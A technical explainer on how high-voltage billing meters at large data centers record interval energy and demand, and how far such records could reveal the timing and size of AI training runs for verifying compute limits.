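# Billing-meter interval data at large data centers, and whether it shows AI training runs

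## Data-center electricity supply and AI training runs

Electricity companies bill their large customers from interval data, which are time-stamped totals of the energy used in each fixed period of the day. At a large data center, the billing meter, or revenue meter, measures the high-voltage supply at the edge of the site. Its readings combine all the electricity used inside, including by computers, cooling and lighting, as well as losses in cables. Some of these sites train AI models, which can keep tens of thousands of processors near full power for months. Several AI governance researchers have therefore suggested electricity records as one way to check whether developers comply with limits on training.

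### From the transmission line to the chip

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. Large data centers measure power in megawatts (MW) and energy in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day. A billing meter records the energy used in each interval. Dividing that energy by the interval's length gives the average power, which utilities call demand, so 25 MWh in 15 minutes means a demand of 100 MW. A load that swung evenly between 50 and 150 MW every second would produce the same 25 MWh reading.

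Electricity reaches a large campus over a transmission line, at 115 kV or 230 kV in the data-center corridor of Northern Virginia. The billing meter measures electricity at the delivery point, where the utility's network ends and the customer's begins. Substation transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear distributes power to the buildings and connects the standby generators.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the losses along the rest of the path. Distribution inside the site loses 2–3% of the energy the site imports. The uninterruptible power supply, a set of converters and batteries that carries the load through short outages, loses 2–4%. Power supplies in the server racks lose another 4–6%, and the regulators beside the chips, which lower the voltage to below one volt, lose 8–12%.

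Cooling also uses electricity. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy that goes into the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and the losses upstream of the servers account for 9–17% of the electricity the site buys. Assuming mid-range values throughout, about 87 MW of every 100 MW at the delivery point reaches the servers and about 74 MW remains after the last regulators, but the billing meter records only the 100 MW total.

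### Training and inference

Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters, a little at a time, until it performs well on a large body of data. A training run is one continuous training process on many accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, mostly graphics processors, or GPUs). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described the large runs of that time as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators together for weeks or months and updating the parameters thousands or millions of times. Inference is using a trained model to answer users.

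Training and inference should load the grid differently. According to Mughees and colleagues, training runs thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for several days to several months. The load varies, sometimes sharply. When chips wait for one another during each iteration or stop to save a copy of the model, facility power can fall toward an idle floor of 20–25% and recover within seconds. Hour by hour, though, they compare training to a large and fairly firm industrial load. Inference load follows user demand, with daily and weekly cycles and bursts when events increase use. The traces they reproduce come from GPUs rather than a billing meter, so the steady profile at the delivery point is an expectation about the combined load of many such chips.

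The stages of a training project also differ greatly in size. *EngGPT2* (2026), written by a small language model's developers, breaks down the model's training by stage. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, took about 23 days on as many as 512 GPUs and used some 235,000 GPU-hours. That is an average of roughly 425 GPUs, so the cluster ran below its maximum much of the time. A further week of "mid-training" used only 64 GPUs, and fine-tuning took about 4,000 more GPU-hours. On a meter sensitive enough to register so small a load, the drop from 512 GPUs to 64 would look much like the end of the project, even though a week of training remained.

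### How long runs last and how large campuses are

The research group Epoch AI keeps a dataset of training times. It measures a run's size in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) the run performs.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
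| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | LG | July 2025 | 133 days | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The duration of a training run does not reliably indicate how much compute it used. EXAONE 4.0 trained for six weeks longer than Grok 3 but used less than a hundredth of the compute.

The newest entry in that dataset is from July 2025, so estimates for later models have to rely on trends. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. In the same analysis, it estimates an economic limit of about nine months, beyond which a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms, and projects that the trend will reach this limit around 2027. In a forecast written with EPRI, an electric-power research institute, Epoch AI expects growth in training times to slow to 10–20% a year because developers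 in a fast-moving field want results sooner. Even a 90-day run spans 8,640 quarter-hour metering intervals.

According to the same forecast, the largest single training runs draw more than 100 MW, and that figure is growing 2.2-fold a year and will reach 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) by 2030. Poleg's chart, *Frontier training power draw*, still showed a record of just over 100 MW in August 2026. The chart uses Epoch AI's own database, so it is not an independent check on the forecast. It can also include only models whose power someone has been able to estimate, so its record is probably best read as a minimum.

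According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data center in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of capacity for computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months. Developers now routinely refer to clusters on this scale. For example, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits a "gigawatt-scale" cluster with making Meta's Muse models possible.

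These figures are estimates of capacity, which differs from what a billing meter would record. Epoch AI expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They exclude cooling, for which Epoch AI adds 20% at peak for companies such as Amazon and Google. With cooling included, New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 MW at the delivery point. A site may also run below full capacity.

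A campus can host several kinds of work at once, and a single training run can span several campuses. According to Epoch AI's forecast with EPRI, companies across the industry divide their computing power roughly equally between final training runs, smaller experiments and inference. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. About half of its computing that year went to research and training and half to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 experiments used more of its research and training computing than final runs did. A 100 MW run would take up a tenth of New Carlisle's power capacity, with other work running alongside it. Google DeepMind has trained single models across several campuses, and such a run would divide its load among several delivery points.

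### Why look for runs in electricity records

Rules on AI training usually define which runs they cover by a compute threshold, stated in FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a pre-training run as a sometimes useful proxy for the risk a model poses, and cites the EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) as signs of how central the measure has become. A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

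Some proposed thresholds are far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Other drafts set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

A threshold in FLOP does not correspond to any particular level of power. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, a load of about 16 MW by the common rule of thumb of 10 MW per 10,000 such chips. At the average pace of that run, the cluster would have crossed 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days and would have needed more than six years to reach 10²⁷. Pre-training the small model in *EngGPT2* needed only a few hundred kilowatts, but it used around 5 × 10²² FLOP (based on the chips' peak speed and the 21% of it that the developers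 achieved), enough to require approval under the draft treaty. A load of a few hundred kilowatts would be too small to notice on the bill of a gigawatt campus.

Electricity is a minor part of most schemes for checking such limits. Shavit proposed that chips log snapshots of the model they were training, which inspectors would compare with the developer's account of the run. The scheme also relied on tracking chip sales so that no large stock escaped inspection. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed energy monitoring as one of ten methods. A government could obtain grid data by espionage, or place devices to measure activity on the grid, and then estimate the number of operations from the energy that reached a data center. The researchers conceded that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations.

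*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the fullest comparison so far, sorts the measures in eight proposals by purpose: keeping monitored sites within the rules, keeping new chips from being diverted, or finding hidden computing capacity. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption, in each case to find hidden capacity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues fits this pattern, since it lists power consumption among the clues for locating chips and assigns inspectors to monitor how the owners use them.

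Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison sorts the proposals a little too neatly. It omits a use that Wasil and colleagues also had in mind, detecting unauthorized runs at known data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is not among the five they compare, proposes putting power meters inside known data centers to check that the computing a developer declares adds up to the total the site performed. Those meters would be purpose-built sensors near the chips, controlled by the verifying parties. None of this work includes a detailed proposal for identifying training runs from the utility's own meter.

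Searching for a hidden data center and timing a training run at a known one require different data. An investigator looking for a hidden facility has to pick one customer out of thousands. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the sign to look for as consumption that stays high and flat around the clock, which hourly or perhaps even daily totals would show. They estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines and smelters can have equally flat loads, so the search yields a list of candidates to narrow down by other methods. At a known data center, the investigator wants to learn what changed and on which day, which requires finer intervals and an unbroken history from that customer's meter.

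An analyst with such a record has three separate things to establish. The first is whether, and when, demand rose to a new level, stayed near it for weeks and fell again. The analyst can attempt this using only the meter readings, without knowing anything about AI.

It is harder to tell whether training caused the change, because new inference customers or a newly opened building can also raise demand and keep it up. Scher and Thiergart thought that telling workloads apart by power consumption was "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive. They were discussing measurements of the chips themselves, which are far more detailed than the data in a bill.

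Of the three, only the amount of computing is directly relevant to a compute threshold. Converting energy into FLOP requires assumptions about the type of chip, the share of the site's load that belonged to the run, and how efficiently the software used the hardware. That efficiency can change within a single run. In *EngGPT2*, the GPUs averaged 21% of their theoretical speed but reached 31% in the best stretches, when each GPU-hour produced about 50% more computing than average.

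## How a high-voltage billing meter produces interval readings

A 230 kV line that supplies 300 MW to a data center carries about 753 amperes in each of its three wires, with about 133,000 volts between each wire and the ground. The electronics in a billing meter work at around 120 volts and a few amperes, so utilities measure scaled-down copies of the line's voltage and current, calculate power from those, and scale the result back up.

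### Scaling the line down

Instrument transformers make the scaled-down copies of the line's voltage and current that the meter measures. A voltage transformer reduces the voltage by a fixed ratio. A current transformer does the same for current, usually producing 5 amperes on the meter's side when the line carries the transformer's full rated current. The line has three wires, or phases, whose alternating voltages peak one after another, and a typical high-voltage installation has one transformer of each type on every phase.

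PG&E's *Electric Revenue High-Voltage Metering* (2024) describes how this large Californian utility meters high-voltage supplies. For supplies between 34.5 kV and 230 kV, PG&E uses single units that house both transformers. At sites that only consume power, PG&E buys and owns these units, and the customer mounts them and provides a room for the meter. The meter cabinet must be within 100 feet of the junction box beside the transformers, because the resistance of longer wires would take the current transformers outside their accuracy limits.

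Suppose the voltage transformers at the 300 MW site have a ratio of 2,000:1 and the current transformers a ratio of 400:1 (which engineers write as 2000:5). The meter receives 66.4 volts and 1.88 amperes from each phase. If voltage and current rise and fall exactly in step, the power measured on each phase is 125 W, and the three phases add up to 375 W. The multiplier is 2,000 × 400 = 800,000, so 375 W at the meter corresponds to 300 MW at the site.

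Ratios differ between utilities. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the US Northwest, normally uses a voltage ratio of 1,150:1 at 230 kV, according to its *Metering Application Requirements* (2024). With the same current transformers, that would give the meter about 115 volts and make the multiplier 460,000. The ratio of 2,000:1 would leave the voltage just under BPA's minimum of 67 volts, but it suits the 69-volt output that the *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) from ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes as typical. An analyst working from raw meter data needs the site's ratios, since a wrong multiplier rescales the entire record.

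One set of transformers can meter a very large load. BPA's standard 2000:5 current transformer for 230 kV is accurate from 1 to 4,000 amperes, and 4,000 amperes at that voltage is nearly 1,600 MW. That is more than the New Carlisle campus could draw, although a campus of that size probably takes its power over several lines.

### From waveforms to a stored total

Inside the meter, converters turn the voltage and current on each phase into digital samples, many times in every cycle of the alternating supply. For each sample, the meter multiplies voltage by current to get the power at that instant and adds the three phases together. It then multiplies by the time between samples, which gives a small amount of energy, and adds this to a running total:

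E = M × Σ (v₁i₁ + v₂i₂ + v₃i₃) × Δt

Here v and i are the sampled voltage and current on each phase, Δt is the time between samples, and M is the multiplier.

At 128 samples per cycle, for example, a meter on a 60 Hz supply would take 7,680 samples a second, easily fast enough to follow the power swings of a training run, whose iteration cycle often lasts about one second. Those swings disappear from the record only because the meter adds up the energy over each interval. They do not make the total wrong, because the meter multiplies each voltage sample by the current at the same moment before summing.

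The meter keeps the running totals in load-profile channels, which are separate columns of its interval record. ERCOT requires four channels on a meter where power can flow both ways: one for energy the site takes from the grid, one for energy it returns, and two for reactive energy. When an interval ends, the meter stores each channel's total with a timestamp and starts again from zero.

Many meters store these totals as counts of pulses, adding one to the count each time a fixed amount of energy has passed. If one pulse is 0.1 Wh at the meter's own scale, a multiplier of 800,000 makes it 80 kWh on the line. Over 15 minutes, that is an average of 0.32 MW, the smallest step that can appear in the demand figures.

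A constant 300 MW load uses 75 MWh in 15 minutes, or 937.5 pulses. Since the meter can only store whole pulses, it would alternate between recording 937 and 938, making the load appear to switch between 299.84 and 300.16 MW. The error does not build up, because energy left over at the end of one interval counts toward the first pulse of the next.

Steps of 0.32 MW are very fine relative to a large training run. Each step equals the power draw of about 320 accelerators at 1 kW each. A 300 kW load, roughly that of the pre-training in *EngGPT2*, adds 75 kWh to each interval, slightly less than one pulse. Averaging over many intervals would recover a change that small if the rest of the site's load stayed constant, but it would not stay constant at a 300 MW data center.

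Utilities choose the pulse size to suit the load. ERCOT requires recorders that can hold at least 4,000 counts in 15 minutes and recommends a setting at which normal flow produces at least a quarter of the recorder's maximum. For a recorder that holds exactly 4,000, that means at least 1,000 counts, so the pulse in the example is a little too large. Halving it to 0.05 Wh would give 1,875 counts at 300 MW and steps of 0.16 MW, and the recorder could still measure demand of up to 640 MW.

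Shorter intervals give better timing but coarser power readings. With an 80 kWh pulse, the smallest step is 0.96 MW over 5 minutes and 0.16 MW over 30 minutes. Some newer meters avoid the issue by storing energy directly in kilowatt-hours. Even then, ERCOT asks utilities to choose the unit so that as little energy as possible carries over from one interval into another.

### Demand over fixed and rolling intervals

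Utilities calculate demand (D = E / T, the interval's energy divided by its length) over either fixed or rolling intervals. Fixed-block demand uses consecutive, non-overlapping intervals, such as 10:00 to 10:15 and 10:15 to 10:30. Rolling demand uses a window of the same length that moves forward in smaller steps. For example, a 15-minute window that moves every 5 minutes covers 10:00 to 10:15, then 10:05 to 10:20.

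The choice between fixed blocks and a rolling window can change a customer's bill considerably. Suppose a site draws 100 MW, jumps to 300 MW at 10:06 and returns to 100 MW at 10:21. The burst lasts 15 minutes but falls across two fixed blocks, which average 220 MW and 180 MW. The rolling window from 10:05 to 10:20 includes 14 minutes of the burst and averages 287 MW. A short peak is therefore less likely to be understated when demand is measured over a rolling window.

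Rolling demand is less convenient than fixed blocks for someone looking for a training run, because it makes a sudden rise look gradual. If the load stays at 300 MW after 10:06, the fixed blocks read 220 MW and then 300 MW, while the rolling windows that end at 10:10, 10:15, 10:20 and 10:25 read 153, 220, 287 and 300 MW. The meter builds those windows from 5-minute totals, which would show the change more sharply, at 260 MW and then 300 MW, so an analyst should ask for the 5-minute totals instead.

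### Accuracy and the timing of a load change

Standards sort metering equipment into accuracy classes, each defined by the largest percentage error allowed under specified conditions. In the United States, ANSI C12.20 covers electricity meters and IEEE C57.13 covers instrument transformers. ERCOT and BPA require the following classes.

| Equipment | ERCOT | BPA |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | 0.2% | 0.1% |
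| Current transformer | 0.3%, or 0.15% as an option | 0.3% or better; typically 0.15% at 230 kV and above |
| Voltage transformer | 0.3%, or 0.15% as an option | 0.3% or better |

BPA combines the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes that separate errors partly cancel. It allows a total error of 1%. Typical 230 kV equipment has errors of 0.15% in the current transformers, 0.3% in the voltage transformers and 0.1% in the meter, which combine to 0.35% before any error from converting the data. ERCOT's standard classes combine to 0.47% by the same method. On a 300 MW load, 0.35% is about 1.1 MW and 0.47% is about 1.4 MW.

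An error of that size matters for the bill, and slightly for an estimate of how much computing a run used. It has almost no effect on when the run appears to start. Take the sudden rise from 100 to 300 MW at 10:06 again, and call the reading before it D₀, the reading for the interval in which it happened D₁, and the reading after it D₂. The share of the middle interval that came after the rise is

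f = (D₁ − D₀) / (D₂ − D₀)

which is (220 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.6. Six-tenths of 15 minutes is 9 minutes, so the rise happened 9 minutes before 10:15. If the meter reads 0.5% high, the three values become 100.5, 221.1 and 301.5 MW, and the share is still exactly 0.6. A constant percentage error multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels out. (The calculation assumes a single abrupt change between two steady levels, and real loads are messier.)

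Ordinary current transformers become less accurate at low load, so the error is not perfectly constant. BPA assumes that its 0.3% accuracy class holds only down to 10% of the rated current, which is 200 amperes for a 2000:5 transformer. If the 300 MW site fell to an idle floor of 25%, the current would be 188 amperes, just below that limit. Even if the error then doubled to 0.6%, it would be less than half a megawatt, compared with a 225 MW drop in load.

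Errors can also drift as equipment ages. ERCOT's *Section 10* (2024), the metering chapter of its market rules, calls for accuracy tests roughly every five years on voltage transformers that use capacitors, but no periodic tests on magnetic ones. ERCOT requires utilities to test every year the meters that it reads itself, and BPA tests its meters at least every two years. Drift over years should be easy to distinguish from a load that jumps within an hour.

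A sudden equipment failure is more troublesome. When one of three current transformers fails on a balanced load, the meter records only two-thirds of the energy. In ERCOT's example, the meter records 30 MWh as 20 MWh. At the 300 MW data center, demand would appear to drop to 200 MW and stay there until someone found the fault. If the record contained only energy totals, this drop would look very much like the end of a training run.

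### Clock synchronization

Errors in a meter's clock shift the start and end of each interval it records. ERCOT's intervals end at 00, 15, 30 and 45 minutes past the hour. For ordinary customers, whose meters the utility reads, ERCOT requires the clock to be within 45 seconds of US national standard time, or 5% of the interval. Meters that ERCOT reads directly must be within 9 seconds, or 1%. Most of these are at power plants and connections between grids, but a customer with at least 10 MW of load that sells ERCOT the ability to reduce its consumption can choose to have one.

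Meter clocks need regular correction to stay within these limits. ERCOT's specification for the meters it reads permits an uncorrected clock to drift by up to two minutes a week, or about 17 seconds a day. BPA's data-collection system contacts each meter hourly or daily and resets the clocks of those it uses only for billing. At power plants and at boundaries with neighboring grids, BPA uses satellite clocks.

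A clock that is 45 seconds wrong puts 45 seconds of energy into the wrong interval. When load rises by 200 MW, that can change one 15-minute reading by 10 MW and shift the estimated start by 45 seconds. This is negligible for a run that lasts weeks, but it could matter to an investigator comparing the meter record with the developer's own logs minute by minute. Daylight saving time could also affect that comparison, because ERCOT's records follow it, so one day in spring has 92 quarter-hour intervals and one in autumn has 100.

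### Loss compensation

The meter is sometimes a short distance from the delivery point. For example, it may be on the low-voltage side of a customer's transformer when the contract puts the delivery point on the high-voltage side. The readings then leave out the energy lost in the transformer, and the utility has to add it.

Transformer losses have two parts. The iron core loses energy whenever the transformer is live, whatever the load. The copper windings lose energy in proportion to the square of the current, as do any power lines between the meter and the delivery point. The correction is therefore

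P(delivery) = P(meter) + P(core) + P(full-load winding and line loss) × (load / full load)²

ERCOT gives an example with a 12 MVA transformer and 7.36 miles of line at 110 kV. The core loses 22.2 kW. With the transformer at full load, the windings lose 51.4 kW and the line loses about 52 kW, for a total of about 1.05% of the load. At half load, the winding and line losses fall to a quarter of those values, and the total is about 0.8% of the load.

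Because the percentage changes with load, the correction does not cancel out as completely as a constant error would, but the effect is small. If the load falls from 12 MW to 6 MW, losses fall by about 77 kW, so leaving out the compensation would misstate the drop by around 1.3% without moving it into another interval.

Utilities differ in where they make the correction. In Texas, the meter normally does the calculation, although ERCOT can approve a single fixed percentage to apply later in its own system. BPA leaves the meter uncorrected and adjusts the data afterwards, so readings taken directly from a BPA meter may differ slightly from those on the bill. A change to the compensation settings could also produce a small step in the record when the load had not changed.

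### Interval lengths in different places

Two sets of rules determine the intervals. Wholesale markets have a settlement interval, the period over which they match customers' energy use with the price at that time. Retail tariffs have a billing-demand interval, over which the utility averages power to find the customer's monthly peak. The two intervals often differ in length, even for the same meter. The table shows the usual arrangements for large customers.

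| Place | Wholesale settlement of customer load | Billing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| California (CAISO) | Mostly 1 hour | 15 minutes at PG&E, which may use 5 for sharply fluctuating loads |
| New York (NYISO) | 1 hour | Set by each utility |
| Northern Virginia (PJM market, Dominion Energy) | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Great Britain | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

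Utilities revise their tariffs often, and many large data centers have individual contracts, so the terms for a particular site may differ.

In California, New York and PJM (the market that covers Virginia and much of the eastern United States), market operators settle generators over 5-minute periods in the real-time market but settle most customer load by the hour. The operator of a market with "five-minute settlement" therefore does not necessarily hold 5-minute readings from every data center.

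Market operators do not always read the customer's meter themselves. Under its *Fifth Replacement FERC Electric Tariff* (2024), CAISO, California's grid operator, reads some meters directly and receives other data from scheduling coordinators, the companies that deal with the market on behalf of generators and customers. In New York, according to NYISO's *13 MST Metering*, the owner of the local transmission network determines the load of any customer that does not have direct metering under the market's rules.

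The utility's record can therefore be finer than the market operator's. ERCOT requires new and replacement meters to be able to record 5-minute intervals, though it settles in 15-minute intervals. If a utility records shorter intervals, it adds them together before sending the data to ERCOT. BPA collects energy readings every 5 minutes but bills for energy by adding up hourly amounts. In Northern Virginia, PJM may need only hourly totals, but Dominion needs half-hour readings to calculate the demand charge. An investigator would usually do better to ask the utility for the data than to ask the market operator.

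For a training run that lasts months, interval length matters mainly at the start and end and during short pauses. If a 10-minute pause cut power to a quarter of its usual level, at least one 5-minute reading would be well below normal. The same pause would lower a half-hour reading by at most 25% and an hourly reading by at most 12.5%.

### What the meter can record beyond the bill

The limits on interval data come mostly from what utilities choose to collect. BPA's standard meter, the SEL-735 from Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, measures both billing data and power quality. Some versions can record the voltage and current waveforms, which would show changes within a single cycle of the supply. Schneider Electric's ION8650, another common choice for high-voltage supplies, has similar functions.

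For customer billing, BPA collects 5-minute energy totals, voltage readings and alarms from its meters. It gets much more detail from the same meter model at power plants and at boundaries with other grids, where operators need live data to balance supply and demand. There, equipment in the substation or a nearby data hub reads the meter every second, and BPA's control center collects the results every two seconds.

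A data center could also record more detail from its own billing meter. BPA lets customers connect to billing-only meters and read power, voltage and energy directly. Its SEL-735 installations can supply up to seven digital signals, including energy pulses, to a customer's equipment. At 300 MW, a pulse worth 80 kWh would arrive about once every 0.96 seconds. A computer that logged when each pulse arrived would have a nearly second-by-second record of the site's power, whereas the meter's 15-minute record would contain only the number of pulses in each interval.

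ERCOT allows utilities to record additional quantities, but any that its own system retrieves must use the same interval as the settlement data, so extra channels in the billing record would not provide more frequent readings. A verification scheme based on one-second readings could probably use the existing meter hardware, but it would need a separate system to collect and store them. Over a 90-day run, that system would handle about 7.8 million readings per channel, compared with 8,640 in the quarter-hour record.

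## Reactive power, power factor and the demand figures on the bill

Besides energy, billing meters at large sites record reactive energy, which comes from a small timing mismatch between voltage and current. Many utilities charge for it, and an analyst might also hope to learn something from it about what the equipment behind the meter is doing.

### The phase shift between voltage and current

On a North American supply, voltage and current each go through 60 cycles a second. In an electric heater they peak together, and power flows only from the grid to the heater. A motor needs a magnetic field, which takes energy from the supply and returns it twice in every cycle. The motor's current peaks slightly later than the voltage, and for a short part of each cycle power flows back toward the grid. Capacitors make the current peak early. Engineers call late current lagging and early current leading.

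They express the shift as an angle, φ, where 360° is a full cycle. For a balanced three-phase load with voltage V between each wire and the ground and current I in each wire,

P = 3VI cos φ

Q = 3VI sin φ

S = 3VI = √(P² + Q²)

P is real power, which does the work. Q is reactive power, the size of the back-and-forth flow, in kvar or Mvar. S is apparent power, in kVA or MVA, which determines how much current the wires carry. Power factor is P divided by S.

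The 300 MW data center on a 230 kV line draws 753 amperes at a power factor of 1. At 0.95, a phase shift of about 18° between voltage and current, the same 300 MW comes with 99 Mvar of reactive power and needs 793 amperes. The extra current does no useful work, but it raises the heat lost in the line by about 11%.

A meter can measure reactive power by multiplying each current sample by the voltage from a quarter of a cycle earlier. Adding up the results gives reactive energy, in kvarh. BPA and ERCOT require a separate reactive channel for each direction of flow, which keeps opposite flows within an interval from canceling out. If a site takes 20 Mvar for half of a 15-minute interval and returns 20 Mvar for the other half, each channel records 2,500 kvarh, whereas a single net channel would record zero.

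The power factor for an interval is

PF = kWh / √(kWh² + kvarh²)

If the 300 MW site draws 75,000 kWh and 18,000 kvarh in 15 minutes, the square root of the sum of their squares is about 77,130 kVAh. The power factor is therefore 75,000 / 77,130, or 0.972, and the average reactive power is 72 Mvar.

The kvarh readings are more useful to an analyst than the power factor. When the power factor is near 1, it hardly responds to reactive power. At 300 MW, an increase from zero to 43 Mvar only lowers it from 1.00 to 0.99. The formula also squares the kvarh, so the result is the same whether the reactive power is leading or lagging.

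### Power-factor clauses

A low power factor requires the utility to use larger lines and transformers to deliver the same energy, so many tariffs penalize it. Oncor, the largest power-delivery company in Texas, adjusts a customer's billing demand when the power factor is below 95%, according to its guide *Commercial Metering*. Oncor uses only the average power factor in the 15-minute interval with the month's highest demand, and makes the adjustment after applying ratchets and transformer losses. A common formula multiplies the demand by 0.95 and divides by the actual power factor, which would turn a 300 MW peak at 0.90 into 317 MW.

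AEP Ohio, which supplies Columbus and many other parts of the state, is more lenient toward data centers that take power at transmission voltage. Under its September 2026 tariff book (AEP Ohio, 2026), they pay $0.95 a month for each kvar, leading or lagging, above 50% of their metered kW, a limit that corresponds to a power factor of about 0.89. A 300 MW site could take 150 Mvar for free, and at 170 Mvar it would pay $19,000 a month, which is trivial on a bill of that size. For ordinary business customers at lower voltages, AEP Ohio uses the month's average power factor instead, which would not show a change partway through the month.

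Connection rules can be stricter than tariffs. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares the requirements of seven North American utilities and grid operators. Ameren, a Midwestern utility, requires customers to correct a power factor outside the range of 95% lagging to 95% leading. California's range is 97% lagging to 99% leading, which would limit a 300 MW site to taking about 75 Mvar or returning about 43 Mvar. Developers meet such limits by adding equipment that holds reactive power down, which also leaves less variation for an analyst to study.

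### Billing demand, minimum demand and ratchets

Billed demand can be far from metered demand, for example under AEP Ohio's tariff for data centers above 25 MW. The tariff took effect on July 23, 2025, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, and the utility revised it in August 2026.

The calculation starts with the highest 30-minute demand of the month. Customers at transmission voltage pay $6.74 per kW of billing demand toward the cost of the transmission system. For 300 MW, that is about $2.02 million a month, excluding energy charges.

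New customers have up to four years to build up to the capacity in their contract. After that, billing demand cannot fall below the larger of two floors:

- a ratchet, equal to 85% of the highest billing demand in the past 11 months;
- a minimum demand, which for contracts above 75 MW is 57.5 MW plus all the capacity above 75 MW, up to a maximum of 85% of the contracted capacity.

A hypothetical site has an 80 MW contract with a minimum billing demand of 62.5 MW. A training run keeps its load at 80 MW until the end of March, after which the site never exceeds 30 MW.

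| Month | Highest 30-minute demand | Billing demand |
|---|---|---|
| March | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| April to the following February | 30 MW | 68 MW |
| The following March | 30 MW | 62.5 MW |

The load falls by 50 MW when the run ends, but billing demand falls by only 12 MW. Billing demand falls again eleven months later, when the March peak no longer counts toward the ratchet. Someone who had only the billing demand might mistake this second drop for a change at the site.

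At larger sites, the floor on billed demand comes almost entirely from the contract minimum. That minimum reaches its highest level, 85% of contract capacity, for contracts above about 117 MW, so a campus with a 300 MW contract pays for at least 255 MW every month. The ratchet could only raise that figure if the site had drawn more than its contract allowed. When a run ends and the load falls to 75 MW, the transmission charge drops from $2.02 million to $1.72 million. Because the owner still pays for most of the capacity, it has a reason to fill the machines with other work, which would make the end of a run harder to see even in the interval data.

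The floor varies by utility and contract. AEP Ohio uses 60% for data centers that signed before the new tariff. Oncor's *Tariff for Retail Delivery Service* applies an 80% ratchet to the distribution system charge. In Virginia, regulators approved a new class for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more, starting January 1, 2027. Certain large customers will have to pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60% of their generation demand, according to Virginian Review's *SCC creates new class for large-scale energy users* (2025).

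### What a monthly peak and total leave out

Bills usually list the metered peak and the month's energy as well as the billing demand. The ratchet doesn't affect the peak and energy figures, but they reduce the whole month to two numbers. Suppose a site that normally draws 100 MW spends ten days of a 30-day month at 300 MW. Its peak is 300 MW and its energy is 120,000 MWh. Both figures would be the same whether the ten days came at the start or the end of the month. They would also be the same if the site instead ran at 300 MW for eight hours every day, which would look more like inference than training.

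The months on either side help a little. If the site drew a steady 100 MW throughout the month before and a steady 300 MW throughout the month after, and the load rose only once, the total implies that the rise came ten days before the end of the month. But the analyst has to assume a single rise and an otherwise flat load, which are what the investigation is supposed to establish. Small errors also add up over a month, so if the rest of the site drew 10 MW more than expected, the estimated start would move by a day and a half. The 1,440 half-hour readings behind the same bill would show the load's shape directly and might date the rise to within one interval.

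The peak and the total give the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is 56% in this example, and a month of uninterrupted training would push it close to 100%. But a high load factor is normal for data centers. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), a presentation by the head of Dominion's data-center practice, puts the data-center industry's load factor in Dominion's territory at about 90%.

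### Reactive power as a sign of the workload

Identifying equipment from reactive power has some precedent. Researchers in non-intrusive load monitoring try to work out which appliances are running in a building from measurements at its supply point. Switching on an appliance changes both real and reactive power, and the two changes together can help identify it. *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2016), a review of the field, calls these the quantities of greatest interest but warns that different appliances' signatures can overlap.

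The overlap is much worse for training and inference, because both can run on the same servers. Server power supplies contain power-factor-correction circuits, which shape the current they draw into a smooth wave in step with the voltage. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes the resulting power factor as close to 1. These circuits respond to how much power the server needs, whatever the calculation, so two workloads with the same power draw should have nearly the same power factor.

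Many data centers use an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that converts incoming power to direct current and then back to alternating current, so the grid connects to the UPS's input converter, not directly to the servers. The operator can choose how much reactive power that converter takes or supplies. In the simulations in *Keeping Data Centers Online in Weak Grids* (2026), the converter follows a power-factor setting, 1.0 by default. With that setting on a weak grid, a jump in computing load caused oscillations and then a collapse of the voltage inside the UPS.

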